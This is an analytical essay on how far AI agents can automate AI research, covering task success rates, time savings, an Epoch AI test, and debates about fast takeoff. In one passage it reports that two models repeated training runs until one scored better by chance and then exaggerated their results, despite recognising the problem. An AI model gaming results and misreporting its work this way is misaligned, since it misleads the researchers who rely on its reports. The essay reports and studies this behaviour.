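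An AI agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks may save less than 46 per cent of the working time, because people have to check its attempts and redo the failures. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours and that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent fails 54 per cent of the time and the person then has to start again, the average task takes 2.1 hours, a saving of about 30 per cent. At the 25 per cent success rate for the hardest category, the saving is about 8 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work which appears finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking is necessary. The saving could be larger than these estimates if people do other work while the agent runs or reuse parts of its failed attempts.

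Researchers find the agents valuable. By October, the typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Infobae reports that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

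#### Coming up with ideas

People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one of them said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Teams working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

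In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested this ability more directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. They had to choose an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

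Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if the amount its method slowed down training is ignored, and even that seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and then exaggerated what they had achieved. Their records show that they recognised the problem with this.

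Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by partly reconstructing the method from memory, but no model matched the original result. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test used a single human discovery, which the experimenters chose because it had worked. A typical human researcher given the same chips might also have failed to match it, so the test does not show how far the models are from average researchers.

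AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests make AI look more capable than it is because they use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a more optimistic conclusion from coding tests. He argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI research because most people he meets at leading companies now write their code entirely through AI. These claims are compatible because writing code and deciding what code to write are both large parts of AI research.

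Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty model AI research as picking apples from a tree. In their model, AI labour is plentiful but can reach only up to a certain height. A new system quickly picks everything within reach, and progress then slows until someone builds one that can reach higher. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about the model, cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's experiments with automated research, in which most of the successful changes were adjustments to existing settings.

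The post also quotes Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at solving the easiest problems in a long list. If he is right, the first results from automated research will exaggerate how long the gains can continue. But the range of problems AI can solve can also grow quickly. The model dates from March 2026, and by October the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled.

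#### From activity to results

More code and more experiments do not necessarily bring proportionally more progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A simple bottleneck could explain the gap. If writing code took 36 per cent of the time behind a release and the rest took as long as before, coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent. Programmers may also have used AI to write code that mattered less. The study covers software in general, and AI research may have different bottlenecks, but it shows why the number of lines of code or agents is a poor measure of progress.

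OpenAI has published one figure closer to the final output. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, compares this with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17 per cent higher, a small difference beside an elevenfold rise in the use of agents. However, the two rates come from different versions of the index, and most of the rise in agent use happened after May 2026. Models take months to develop, so the index may not yet show the full effect of this rise.

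### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether AI research will accelerate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself, but sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

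Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Some regarded computing as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others saw physical limits to growth. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two argued that the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. The Epoch test and OpenAI's account of its own models, a year later, fit this expectation.

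Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched models overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and tend to hire believers. Academics have incentives too. One academic said that criticism is part of academic culture, and another said that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

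The interviews are more useful for understanding the disagreement than for measuring it. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team recruited some participants because they had written about self-improving AI, and others through personal recommendations. The interviews also took place before almost all of the evidence from 2026 appeared.

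### How sceptics and defenders read the evidence

A sceptic can accept an r of about 1 and still expect gradual progress. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing, and the agents of 2026 were weakest at work that an unaided AI researcher would have to do well. Another obstacle is that training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a new method made training 30 times as efficient, developers could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. But any gain used to shorten training is no longer available for improving the model, and no one knows how short training runs could become.

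Defenders of fast takeoff can reply that most estimates of r are close to 1 or above it, and that the agents were improving so quickly that their weaknesses in 2026 may not last. Companies would also keep buying chips once AI could do research, so estimates that assume fixed hardware are cautious unless shortages or governments limit the supply.

Neither side can learn from these data how long the returns would last. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. They doubt that this limit is just above human ability, partly because they expect training to use far more computing than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which suggests that learning could become more efficient.

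The history of AI research also contains no example of full automation, since people have always chosen the goals and judged the results. Tadepalli assumes that some tasks will always need people, so his model cannot describe fully automated research. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as a gain in efficiency on one task. If such an AI could choose experiments far more wisely than people do, it might make much better use of scarce computing, and the estimates would be too low.

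The computing bottleneck is easier to test before that stage arrives. Companies could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI labour, then compare what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials of this kind. A trial would measure substitution between computing power and AI labour only over the range of resources the teams received, and a developer with a million AI researchers would be far outside that range.
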